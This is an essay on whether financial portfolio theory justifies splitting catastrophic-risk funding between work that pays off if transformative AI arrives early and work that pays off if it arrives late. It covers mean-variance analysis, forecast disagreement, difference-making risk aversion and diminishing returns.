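# Financial portfolio theory as a guide to dividing catastrophic-risk work across AI timelines

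## What investors mean by diversification, and how it is applied to AI timelines

Governments, foundations and private donors pay for work that lowers the chance of a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over advanced AI. How much good that work does often depends on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Early work is work on catastrophic risk that is valuable mainly if transformative AI arrives soon. For example, an emergency plan for the AI systems of 2027 does most good if transformative AI is a year or two away. Late work is valuable mainly if transformative AI arrives late. A doctoral programme whose first students graduate in 2032, for example, does most good if transformative AI is decades away.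 Much work on non-AI catastrophes is also late work, because it needs many years to produce results.

A funder's AI timelines are a probability distribution over when advanced AI will arrive. Funders with a wide distribution often borrow the advice given to investors to diversify and hedge. In finance, that advice rests on a theory that makes specific assumptions and gives numerical answers, so we can check which parts of it apply to philanthropy.

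### Expected return, variance and covariance

The modern theory of diversification comes from Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). Markowitz first considered the rule that an investor should maximise expected return. An asset's expected return is the average of its possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. A portfolio's expected return is the average of its assets' expected returns, weighted by the share of the budget in each. This average can't exceed the highest expected return among the assets, so an investor who follows the rule puts everything into the asset with the highest expected return. If two assets tie for the highest, any mixture of them is as good as either one alone, but no better. Markowitz rejected the rule because it never makes diversification the better choice, even though diversification is, he wrote, "both observed and sensible".

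His replacement rule adds a second quantity, variance, which is the average squared difference between a return and its expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the return. The investor wants a high expected return and a low variance. The variance of a mixture also depends on the covariance of each pair of assets, which is the product of the two returns' differences from their expected values, averaged over all possible outcomes. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how strongly two results tend to be good or bad in the same states of the world.

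Suppose an investor puts a share *w* of the budget into asset 1 and the rest into asset 2. Write μ for expected return, σ for standard deviation and ρ for the correlation. Then

expected return = *w*μ₁ + (1 − *w*)μ₂

variance = *w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂

Diversification can reduce risk without lowering expected return because expected return depends linearly on the share of money in each asset, while variance depends on the squares and products of those shares. Suppose an investor puts half their money in each of two stocks, both with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%. The portfolio's expected return is 6% whatever the correlation between the stocks. Its standard deviation is 20% if the correlation is +1, 17.3% if it is 0.5, and 14.1% if it is zero. At a correlation of −1, the standard deviation is zero because an equal gain on one stock offsets every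 loss on the other.

Diversification depends on how differently assets behave as well as on how many an investor owns. Markowitz gives the example of sixty railway securities, which tend to do badly together and so diversify an investor less well than the same sum spread over railways, utilities, mines and factories. *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) calls this the "law of the average covariance". With *n* equal holdings, the variance of the portfolio is 1/*n* times the average variance plus (1 − 1/*n*) times the average covariance. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the portfolio's variance approaches the average covariance.

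A portfolio is efficient if no other portfolio offers a higher expected return at the same variance, or a lower variance at the same expected return. There are usually many efficient portfolios, and the choice among them depends on how much expected return the investor will give up for lower variance. Lindbeck (1990), in *Award ceremony speech*, given for that year's Nobel prize in economics, credited Markowitz with a pioneering contribution to a subject that had hardly any theory before the 1950s. Palomar (2024), in *Portfolio Optimization*, says most professional investors either combine Markowitz's formula with rules of thumb or avoid it altogether.

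### Why investors dislike variance

The usual reason given for minding variance is that each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. Losing $50,000 therefore hurts more than gaining $50,000 helps, so a gamble with equal chances of each lowers a person's expected well-being even though it leaves their expected wealth unchanged.

Economists measure risk aversion with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, or more plainly, curvature. If a person's wealth is *W* and the curvature is η, the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/*W*^η. At a curvature of 0, every dollar is worth the same, and the person is risk-neutral, caring only about the expected amount and not how much the result may vary. At a curvature of 1, which corresponds to a logarithmic scale of value, doubling a person's wealth halves the value of the next dollar. At 2, doubling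 it cuts that value to a quarter. For a philanthropic cause, curvature is how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as everyone's total spending on the problem grows.

A coin toss shows how curvature leads to a dislike of variance. Heads leaves a person with $150,000 and tails with $50,000, so the mean is $100,000, and a risk-neutral person would value the gamble at exactly that. A person with a curvature of 1 would value it at about $86,600, the amount whose logarithm is the average of the logarithms of $150,000 and $50,000. That person would give up as much as $13,400 of the mean to avoid the risk. Multiplying half the curvature by the variance and dividing by the mean gives nearly the same figure, $12,500. So an investor who looks only at mean and variance comes close to the result of the full calculation of well-being.

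How closely mean-variance analysis approximates expected-utility maximization has long been a technical question. Earlier derivations needed special assumptions about either the investor's preferences or the distribution of returns. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, avoids these assumptions and finds that adding one more term to the approximation yields an essentially identical portfolio. The approximation is still least reliable for gambles in which the investor may lose everything, because ending with nothing is infinitely bad on a logarithmic scale but adds only a finite amount to variance. A philanthropist deciding between early and late work faces such gambles, because a project that needs twenty years may achieve nothing if there are only three.

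### From shares to lines of work

When the theory is applied to catastrophic risk, each line of work is treated as an asset and a funder's grants as a portfolio. The return on a dollar is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that it buys. The states of the world, which for an investor might be recession and boom, are the possible dates of transformative AI. Early work yields its return if transformative AI arrives early, and late work if it arrives late.

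People in the field already apply these terms to AI timelines. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes of humanity's "portfolio" of activities and of hedging against AI arriving early. A hedge is a position taken because it pays off when one's other positions do badly. But two of the conditions in the 1952 paper deserve attention before anyone relies on the analogy.

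Markowitz assumed, in a footnote, that the return on a security does not depend on how much of it the investor holds. This is reasonable for a saver who buys a few hundred shares of a large company, but much less so for a foundation that supplies much of the money in a small research field, where the tenth grant may go to a weaker project than the first.

Stock-market investors and funders of AI risk work also differ in where they get their probabilities. Markowitz divided choosing a portfolio into two stages, forming beliefs about future performance and then choosing based on those beliefs, and he dealt only with the second. For the first, he suggested starting from past returns and having practical people adjust the figures by judgment. A stock-market investor has a long record of prices to start from. Transformative AI has never arrived, so a funder has only judgment to rely on, and people's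 judgments differ a great deal.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In the Forethought essay, Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a one in ten chance that it arrives before about 2029 and a one in ten chance that it arrives after about 2126. By transformative AI he means a system that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives such a wide range partly because well-informed people from several disciplines have argued about the date for years without converging. Someone with a narrow distribution has to assume that nearly all the peers who disagree are wrong.

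Forecasters known for predicting early dates also have wide distributions. Ord reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later.

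Those numbers are from early 2026, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect advanced AI much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding tools had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then, on 5 November, the research group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the whole group, including Kokotajlo, now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously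 given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

There are good reasons not to treat the November figures as settled. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind the METR estimate, so outsiders cannot check it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the direction of the change but kept his probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. Naam makes a more thorough objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which looks at how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work. The real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of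 METR's benchmark trend would imply.

Senior people at the companies have also shortened their timelines. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly AI that matches human intellectual ability) within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he said five to ten. Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

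Larger groups give much later dates. The LEAP panel of experts, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, explains that the panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Lee contrasts this with the "AGI 2027" prediction at the end of the year's *State of AI Report*, which doesn't define AGI and so gives no clear way to score the prediction. A survey by the research project AI Impacts found a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports these figures, which come from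 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024. They were about a tenth of those invited, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

Two similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, which suggests that some of the spread comes from wording. Replacing AI researchers is also a lower bar than changing civilisation, and AI could do the second months or decades after the first. But wording cannot explain all of the spread, because Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree about what today's systems can do. Splitting the difference is not safe either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with the last eighteen months of progress. He found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most.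 Experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly. This is some reason to discount the latest dates, but eighteen months of benchmark progress is weak evidence for judging a forecast about 2050.

Forecasts differ so much that a funder who wants a single probability of transformative AI arriving soon can defend almost any figure in a wide range. Ord puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about 1 in 5. Before Kokotajlo shortened his timelines, he put the chance of arrival by January 2033 at 63%.

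### A budget to divide

In a simple example, transformative AI arrives either early, with a probability of 30%, or late, with a probability of 70%. The 30% is illustrative, not a forecast, although it lies within the band. A dollar of early work yields 3 units of good if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise. A dollar of late work yields 1 unit if AI arrives late and nothing otherwise. A unit can stand for any small reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The example assumes for now that each additional dollar spent on the same kind of work does as much good as the last.

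The expected return on a dollar of early work is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and on a dollar of late work 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The variance is the average squared yield minus the square of the mean, which gives 0.3 × 9 − 0.81 = 1.89 for early work and 0.7 × 1 − 0.49 = 0.21 for late work. The two never yield a return in the same state, so the average of their product is zero and the covariance is 0 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.63. The standard deviations are about 1.375 and 0.458, and their product is 0.63, so the correlation is exactly −1.

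When two investments have a correlation of −1, some mixture of them has no variance. A funder who puts a share *w* into early work gets 3*w* per dollar of budget if AI arrives early and 1 − *w* if it arrives late. These returns are equal when *w* is one quarter, so that mixture has no variance.

| Share in early work | Yield if AI is early | Yield if AI is late | Expected yield | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
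| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.89 |

Spending the whole budget on late timelines is inefficient by Markowitz's standard, because an even split between early and late timelines has the same variance and a higher expected good. In this example, any budget that gives early timelines less than 25% is inefficient. From 25% upwards, the funder can increase the expected good only by accepting more variance.

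The 25% share for early work does not depend on the probability of early arrival. If that probability is *p*, the variance of the mixture is *p*(1 − *p*)(4*w* − 1)², which is zero at *w* = 25% for any *p*. The yield of 0.75 does not depend on *p* either, which makes this mixture very attractive to a funder who has just read the forecasts above. A risk-neutral funder's choice does depend on *p*. In this example early and late work have the same expected return when *p* is 25%, so a risk-neutral funder who believes *p* is 30% puts the whole budget into early work, and one who accepts Ord's 1 in 5 puts it all into late work, even if the two agree about nearly everything else.

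However, the safe split puts less money into early work as that work becomes more productive. Suppose early work becomes three times as productive and yields 9 units per dollar. The split with no variance now puts only 10% of the budget into early work, since that tenth yields 0.9 if AI is early and the other nine-tenths yield 0.9 if AI is late. Meanwhile, the expected yield of an all-early budget has risen from 0.9 to 2.7, so a funder who insists on certainty gives up two-thirds of the expected good.

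With the original numbers, the sacrifice is smaller. Early work alone yields 0.9 on average, but in seven cases out of ten it yields nothing. The 25% split yields 0.75 every time. Choosing certainty therefore lowers the expected reduction in the chance of catastrophe by 0.15 units, or one sixth. An investor might well accept a loss like that, because investors live on their own money and the last dollars matter less to them than the first. Should a philanthropist accept it too?

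## Whose risk counts: the world's outcome or the funder's own difference

A funder worried about risk might be concerned about bad outcomes for the world, how much its own grants will achieve, or losing its own money. These concerns are nearly the same for someone saving for retirement, because the saver makes the choice, owns the result and lives on the money, but they differ for a philanthropist and lead to different splits of the same budget.

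Suppose the funder in the example above has $1 to spend and values results on a logarithmic scale. If it applies that scale only to its own results, it chooses the share *w* of early work that maximises 0.3 × ln(3*w*) + 0.7 × ln(1 − *w*). That share is 30%, the same as the probability that AI arrives early. If it instead applies the scale to everyone's results together, and other people's work already yields 1,000 units of good whether AI arrives early or late, the best share is 100%. The funder's beliefs, budget and scale are the same in both cases.

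### If the only outcomes are catastrophe and survival

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, catastrophe and survival, and the funder cares about nothing else. Write *P* for the overall probability of survival, and u(S) and u(C) for the value of survival and of catastrophe. The expected value is then

*P* × u(S) + (1 − *P*) × u(C) = u(C) + *P* × [u(S) − u(C)]

Grants do not change u(S) or u(C), so the funder can raise this sum only by raising *P*. Being more averse to risk makes no difference, because risk aversion depends on how value curves across three or more levels, and here there are only two.

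The arrival date of AI matters only through *P*, the average chance of survival across all dates, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each dollar in the example stands for $1 million, and each unit of good for a hundredth of a percentage point off the chance of catastrophe. The funder has $100 million, and without its help the chance of survival is 80% whenever AI arrives. If it spends everything on early work, the chance rises to 83% if AI is early and stays at 80% if AI is late, for an average of 80.9%. If it spends a quarter of the budget on early work and the rest on late work, the chance is 80.75% in either case. Anyone who maximises expected utility prefers 80.9%, however cautious they are.

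The all-early budget looked dangerous because of variance in a probability, but the world either survives or doesn't. If survival counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, the variance of the outcome is *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.1545 for the all-early budget and 0.1554 for the "safe" split. The all-early budget therefore makes the world's outcome very slightly more certain.

This argument assumes expected utility theory, in which risk aversion can only come from the curvature of the value scale. Some philosophers think that is too strict. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) holds that a rational person may choose two units of utility for sure over a coin toss for five or none, even though the toss averages 2.5 and utility already includes any curvature.

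Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, uses a theory that allows this. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds the increase in value from each outcome to the next, multiplied by a weight. The weight is a risk function, *r*, applied to the probability of doing at least as well as the better of the two outcomes. In her example, a day at the beach is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if warm and 6 if hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so its expected utility is 4. For a cautious person whose risk function squares every probability, it is worth 2 + 0.8² × 1 + 0.4² × 3 = 3.12.

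With only two outcomes, Buchak's formula reduces to u(C) + *r*(*P*) × [u(S) − u(C)]. As long as *r* rises with *P*, the best budget is still the one with the highest chance of survival. If *r* squares the probability, 80.9% becomes 65.4% and 80.75% becomes 65.2%, so both budgets look worse but their order stays the same. A person who looked only at the worst case would give no weight to any probability short of certainty, and so would be indifferent between the split and the other budget.

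### When outcomes come in many grades

Real outcomes are more varied. A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity, an AI could leave people alive but powerless, and a surviving civilisation could flourish or be miserable. With three or more levels of value, two projects can have the same expected value and still make different outcomes more likely, so attitudes to risk start to matter.

Buchak compares three programmes in a world where a bad event has a utility of −100, a good event 100 and the neutral case 0. "Existential insurance" moves one percentage point of probability from the bad event to the neutral case. A "steady increase" programme makes the neutral case slightly better. An "existential lottery" ticket moves one percentage point from the neutral case to the good event. Each programme adds 1 unit of expected utility. If the bad and good events each have a 10% probability, someone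 who squares probabilities values the insurance at 1.81, the steady increase at 1.00 and the lottery ticket at 0.21.

A funder who is averse to bad outcomes for the world should lean towards work that prevents the worst of them. That could favour early or late work, depending on which catastrophes each prevents. This aversion alone doesn't justify dividing a budget, because the work that is the best use of the first dollar is normally the best use of the next one too.

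It is also open to dispute which way risk aversion should push the choice, because survival can turn out better or worse. Some philosophers have argued that when other people bear a risk and we don't know their attitude to it, we should choose cautiously on their behalf. They infer that caution makes preventing extinction less attractive, since a long future brings serious risks of its own. Mogensen raises objections to this inference in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Buchak leaves open whether donors should use their own attitude to risk, that of the people they help, or some objective standard.

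The two-outcome argument is therefore strongest for a funder concerned almost entirely with extinction, and weaker for one that also funds work on pandemics or nuclear war, which could kill anywhere from thousands of people to everyone.

### Why a small contributor is nearly risk-neutral

Even a funder who strongly dislikes bad outcomes for the world has little reason to mind variance in its own results if those results are a small part of the total. Let *W* be the good that everyone else achieves, *d* the good that the funder adds, and *U* the value of the total. When *d* is small compared with *W*,

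*U*(*W* + *d*) ≈ *U*(*W*) + *U*′(*W*)*d* + ½*U*″(*W*)*d*²

Here *U*′ is the value of one more unit of good, and *U*″ is the rate at which that value changes as the total grows. With a curvature of η, *U*″ equals −η*U*′/*W*. Averaging over all states of the world and dividing by the value of one more unit gives the approximate worth of the contribution:

mean of *d* − (η/*W*) × covariance of *d* and *W* − (η/2*W*) × mean of *d*²

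In the two fractions, *W* stands for its average. The mean of *d*² is the variance of *d* plus the square of its mean, and a sure contribution with the same mean has the same squared-mean term. The variance therefore lowers the value of the funder's contribution by (η/2*W*) times the variance. If the funder doubles its budget and keeps the same mix of projects, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the reduction doubles as a fraction of the mean. The smaller the funder's share of the total, the closer this reduction is to zero.

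Suppose *W* is 1,000 and the scale is logarithmic. A small funder can add exactly 1 unit, or toss a coin and add 0 or 2. The toss has a variance of 1, so it costs 1/2,000 of a unit, or 0.05% of its mean. A funder a hundred times larger chooses between a sure 100 and a toss for 0 or 200. The variance is now 10,000 and the cost about 5 units, or 5% of the mean. (Working directly with logarithms gives 4.6%, because 200 is no longer small compared with 1,000.)

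The same calculation explains the 100% answer for the funder with $1. On a logarithmic scale and with *W* fixed at 1,000, a funder puts everything into early work until its budget passes about $95. With $200, it puts about 63% into early work.

The covariance term does not shrink in this way, because it doubles when the budget doubles and so stays the same fraction of the mean. Suppose *W* is equally likely to be 800 or 1,200. A project that adds 2 when *W* is 1,200 and nothing when it is 800 is worth about 20% less than a sure contribution of 1. If it adds the 2 when *W* is 800 instead, it is worth about 20% more. Both percentages would be nearly the same for a funder a hundred times smaller. Markowitz's law of the average covariance applies here too, with the world's total in place of the portfolio. A small funder who cares about the world's outcome should ask whether its work succeeds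 when things are otherwise going badly, and can mostly ignore how widely its own results vary.

Some results about background risk use stochastic dominance to support the same conclusion without assuming expected utility theory. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some level. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers a coin toss that adds 2 or subtracts 1. On its own, the toss does not dominate doing nothing, because it might leave things worse. But the choice can change if the total also depends on a background that the chooser is very unsure about. For any level *x*, a win lifts the total to at least *x* if the background is within the two units just below *x*, and a loss drops it below *x* if the background is within the one unit just above. If the uncertainty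 is wide enough that the background is more likely to be in the two-unit range for every *x*, the toss improves the chance of reaching every level.

*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) generalises this by showing that, for any bounded gamble with a positive mean, some amount of background risk makes accepting it the dominant choice. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that, when two gambles have different means, enough background risk can make the one with the higher mean dominant. Buchak accepts that this can stop even a cautious donor from diversifying, provided the background is widely dispersed and extreme values are likely enough. However, these results apply to background risk that is independent of the gamble, so they may not hold for a funder choosing between early and late work. The date transformative AI arrives may well affect both what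 the funder's grants achieve and how well the world does without them.

### Wanting one's own grants to matter

Many donors who want to diversify are thinking about their own contribution rather than the world's total. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this difference-making risk aversion, which is aversion to uncertainty about how much better one's own choice makes the world, and above all to the chance that the choice achieves nothing. In one of their examples, Mustafa has $1,000 to give to a malaria charity or a deworming charity, and he thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he gives everything to one, he has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Splitting the money might reduce that to 25%.

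Funders have an understandable reason to be cautious about the difference they make. If a donor's malaria nets save children, the donor has done something significant with their life. If they fund work against extinction and it makes no difference, their sacrifice can seem to have been for nothing. This caution also leads directly to diversification. In Buchak's example, a donor has $200 for two charities. One will do 1 unit of good per $100 and the other 2, with equal odds as to which is better. Giving everything to one charity yields 2 or 4 units, and splitting yields 3 for sure. If the donor squares the probability of getting the extra 2 units, the first option is worth 2.5 and the split 3. The calculation assumes that nothing else about the world is uncertain, which, as Buchak points out, is what someone assumes when they count only the difference they make.

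It is less clear how many donors think this way. The economist Clair Null asked 200 real donors to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, even when matching funds made some gifts worth more than others, and they gave up matching money equal to 25% of the value of their gifts. Two-thirds of those who split their gifts did so for the "warm glow" of giving. The rest seemed to dislike uncertainty about how much good their gifts would do. Some professed caution may also be self-serving. *I Choose For You* (2026) describes an experiment by Exley in which people used the risk that a charity would receive nothing as an excuse to be selfish.

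Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. One of their arguments uses a fair coin and these outcomes for the world:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Under both A and B, the world has a 50% chance of being worth 10. Otherwise it is worth 20 under A and 20 + *x* under B, where *x* is positive. B therefore stochastically dominates A, and anyone concerned only with how good the world is should choose it. But A adds exactly 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + *x* on tails. If *x* is small enough, a donor who is averse to risk in their own difference chooses A. A donor who values their difference by its square root would do so for any *x* below 20. (The 2022 working paper gives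 2.5, which looks like a slip.) Early work can resemble B. If the world does worse when AI arrives early, early work achieves a lot when things are going badly and nothing when they are going well anyway.

Their other argument is about donors acting together. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are perfectly anticorrelated, so if both choose the risky one, they save exactly four lives without harm. If both want to be sure of making a difference, they choose the safe projects, which also save four lives in total but do the small harm twice.

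The early and late funders in the running example can make the same mistake. Suppose four funders have $1 each and all of them put 25% into early work. Each achieves 0.75 units whenever AI arrives, for a total of 3. The total would still be 3 in both cases if one funder put everything into early work and the other three put everything into late work. Now suppose running two programmes instead of one reduces what each funder achieves by 0.05 units. If all four diversify separately, the world loses 0.2 units for certain, and the only benefit is that no single funder bears the risk of its grants failing.

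Disagreement among forecasters gives a cautious funder another reason to choose the 25% split. Suppose the funder thinks the probability of early arrival could be anywhere from 20% to 63%, the range between Ord's and Kokotajlo's earlier figures. An all-early budget then has an expected yield between 0.6 and 1.89, and an all-late budget between 0.37 and 0.8. The 25% split has an expected yield of 0.75 across the whole range, so a funder who judges every budget by its lowest expected yield would choose it. Greaves and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, can also leave a group of donors with a certainly worse result when each donor applies it to the difference they make themselves.

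Greaves and colleagues conclude that caring about one's own difference can't be pure benevolence, not that it is wrong. A donor could reply that they also want a meaningful life. Greaves and colleagues answer that if the meaning was supposed to come from being benevolent, it is odd to seek it through choices that benevolence would reject. *Better difference-making views* offers a more technical reply, which changes how the difference is measured. It sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with those of doing nothing, instead of comparing them state by state. In the table above, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 20 + *x*. Comparing worst with worst and best with best, A adds 10 and 10 while B adds 10 and 10 + *x*, so B wins. This removes the conflict, but some of the revised views could favour risky bets even more than risk neutrality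 does, which would not suit a donor who wanted to avoid risk.

The best defence of caution about one's own difference is that it is a useful rule of thumb for doing good. A foundation usually knows far more about what its grants achieve than about how well the world will do without them, so it may make fewer mistakes if it concentrates on its grants. A foundation with nothing to show after ten years may also lose the donors and staff it needs for the next ten. These are sensible reasons for some caution, but only where that caution benefits the world. The rule is particularly weak for AI timelines because it ignores how the funder's results vary with everyone else's, which is the one kind of risk that stays important for a small funder.

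### Can caution justify a split?

In *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, Karthik Tadepalli tries to justify diversification more formally. He considers someone dividing money between two causes without knowing how much good a dollar does in either. If they maximise expected value, they put everything into the cause that looks better on average. Tadepalli then considers a minimax rule, which minimises the largest possible loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. If neither cause can do harm, this rule divides the money in proportion to the most good a dollar could do in each.

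Tadepalli also simulates a risk-averse person who values each additional unit of good less as the total grows. For that person, putting all the money into the cause that looks best is most often the right choice, but when it is wrong, its errors are large. Dividing the money in proportion to each cause's estimated value is rarely the best choice, but it has the lowest average squared error relative to the ideal split.

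In the running example, a dollar can do at most 3 units of good in early work and 1 in late work, so the minimax rule puts 75% of the money into early work. The best guesses are 0.9 units for early work and 0.7 for late work, so the proportional rule puts 56% into early work.

| What the funder does | Share in early work | Yield if AI is early | Yield if AI is late | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
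| Maximises expected good | 100% | 3.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Minimises the largest loss in hindsight | 75% | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Divides in proportion to best guesses | 56% | 1.69 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Applies a logarithmic scale to its own results | 30% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Makes its own results certain | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last four rows are all cautious in some sense, but the share they recommend for early work ranges from 25% to 75%. Advising a funder to be careful therefore doesn't determine how much early work it should fund, or even whether early work should get more than half.

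A reader of Tadepalli's post objected that showing which preferences lead to diversification doesn't show that anyone should have them. A taste for risk would explain why people buy lottery tickets without making the tickets a good purchase. In the reader's example, a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people or help one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently risk-averse donor helps one for certain, yet both people would prefer the gamble, which gives each of them a 60% chance of help instead of 50%. The fifth person helped gains as much as the first did, even though a fifth apple naturally matters less to someone than the first.

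Tadepalli replied that he starts from his own risk aversion and doesn't try to argue others into it. He also said that risk neutrality has absurd consequences. In the St Petersburg game, a prize doubles with every toss of a coin until the game ends, so its expected value is infinite and a risk-neutral person should pay any price to play. This is a real problem for risk neutrality, but as the reader pointed out, risk aversion doesn't solve it. If the prizes grow fast enough, the game has infinite expected value even on a logarithmic scale. Choosing between early and late work also involves nothing like an infinite prize.

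### Losing the money

The large funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in *Worldview Diversification* that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors because "there's no philanthropic equivalent to going bankrupt". This is mostly right for a single grant. A bankrupt investor has nothing to live on and nothing left to invest. A foundation meant to give the money away anyway, and if the grant fails, it can make another one next year.

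A foundation can lose its endowment through bad investments, and a donor can lose a fortune before giving it away. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, much of the giving its founder had promised was lost. Later that month, Wiblin (2022) stressed in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* that returns to additional money are certainly not linear at large scales. If a donor funds much of a field, losing their whole fortune would hurt the field more than doubling that fortune would help it. The difference is slight for a small donor, because someone else might make their best grants instead.

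Extinction is like bankruptcy in that nothing that happens afterwards can make up for it. But the ruin would be the world's, and an unsuccessful grant does not usually make it more likely. If a funder pays for work aimed at early AI and AI arrives late, the chance of extinction is the same as if the funder had done nothing. A grant that might speed up the development of dangerous AI is different, because it puts other people's survival at risk. The funder should count that danger in full when estimating how the grant changes the chance of catastrophe, but then has no reason to subtract a further penalty for variance. Because extinction is permanent, each percentage point of survival is more valuable, which is a reason to gain as many of them as possible.

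Coefficient Giving diversifies mainly because its worldviews rest on different values, such as how much animals matter, and it sees no neutral way to compare them. It doesn't diversify out of fear of bankruptcy, and an earlier Coefficient Giving post granted that there is a case for backing a single worldview if one isn't worried about the "risk" of doing no good. Differing values are a weak reason to split money between early and late work on the same catastrophe, where people disagree mainly about a date and can measure both kinds of work by the same reduction in risk. The funder's other main reason, that each area has only so many excellent opportunities, applies much more directly. A funder who puts everything into one area will eventually pay for weak projects there while strong ones elsewhere go unfunded.

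## Diminishing returns as the reason to divide a budget

In the running example, a risk-neutral funder puts everything into early work because every dollar does as much good as the one before it. In practice the best projects run out, and at some point the next dollar of early work does less expected good than the first dollar of late work. Even a risk-neutral funder should then divide the budget between the two.

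Dividing the money then achieves more expected good than either kind of work could alone, a gain that diversification never offers Markowitz's investor.

### Spend until the last dollars do equal good

Suppose a funder has allocated its whole budget, and the last dollar of early work produces 0.6 units of expected good while the last dollar of late work produces 0.8. Moving one dollar from early to late work gains 0.2 units. The funder can keep moving money until the last dollar of each produces the same expected good, after which no transfer helps. A line of work gets nothing if even its first dollar would produce less expected good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

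The rule assumes that returns fall steadily as spending grows. The rule can fail for a research institute that achieves nothing on less than $20 million, because the first dollars look worthless on their own. The funder then has to compare whole budgets, with and without the institute.

Turning the rule into a formula requires one more term. Leverage is how much good a dollar does if transformative AI arrives at a given time. Write *p* for the probability that AI arrives when a line of work pays off, *L* for its leverage, and *x* for spending on it, in multiples of some reference amount. With a constant curvature of η, the expected good of the next dollar is

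*p* × *L* × *x*^(−η)

The funder sets this equal to the same number, λ, for every line of work. Solving for spending gives

*x* = (*pL*/λ)^(1/η)

Since λ is the same for every line, spending on each line is proportional to (*pL*)^(1/η), where *p* is probability and *L* is leverage. The formula includes neither variance nor correlation.

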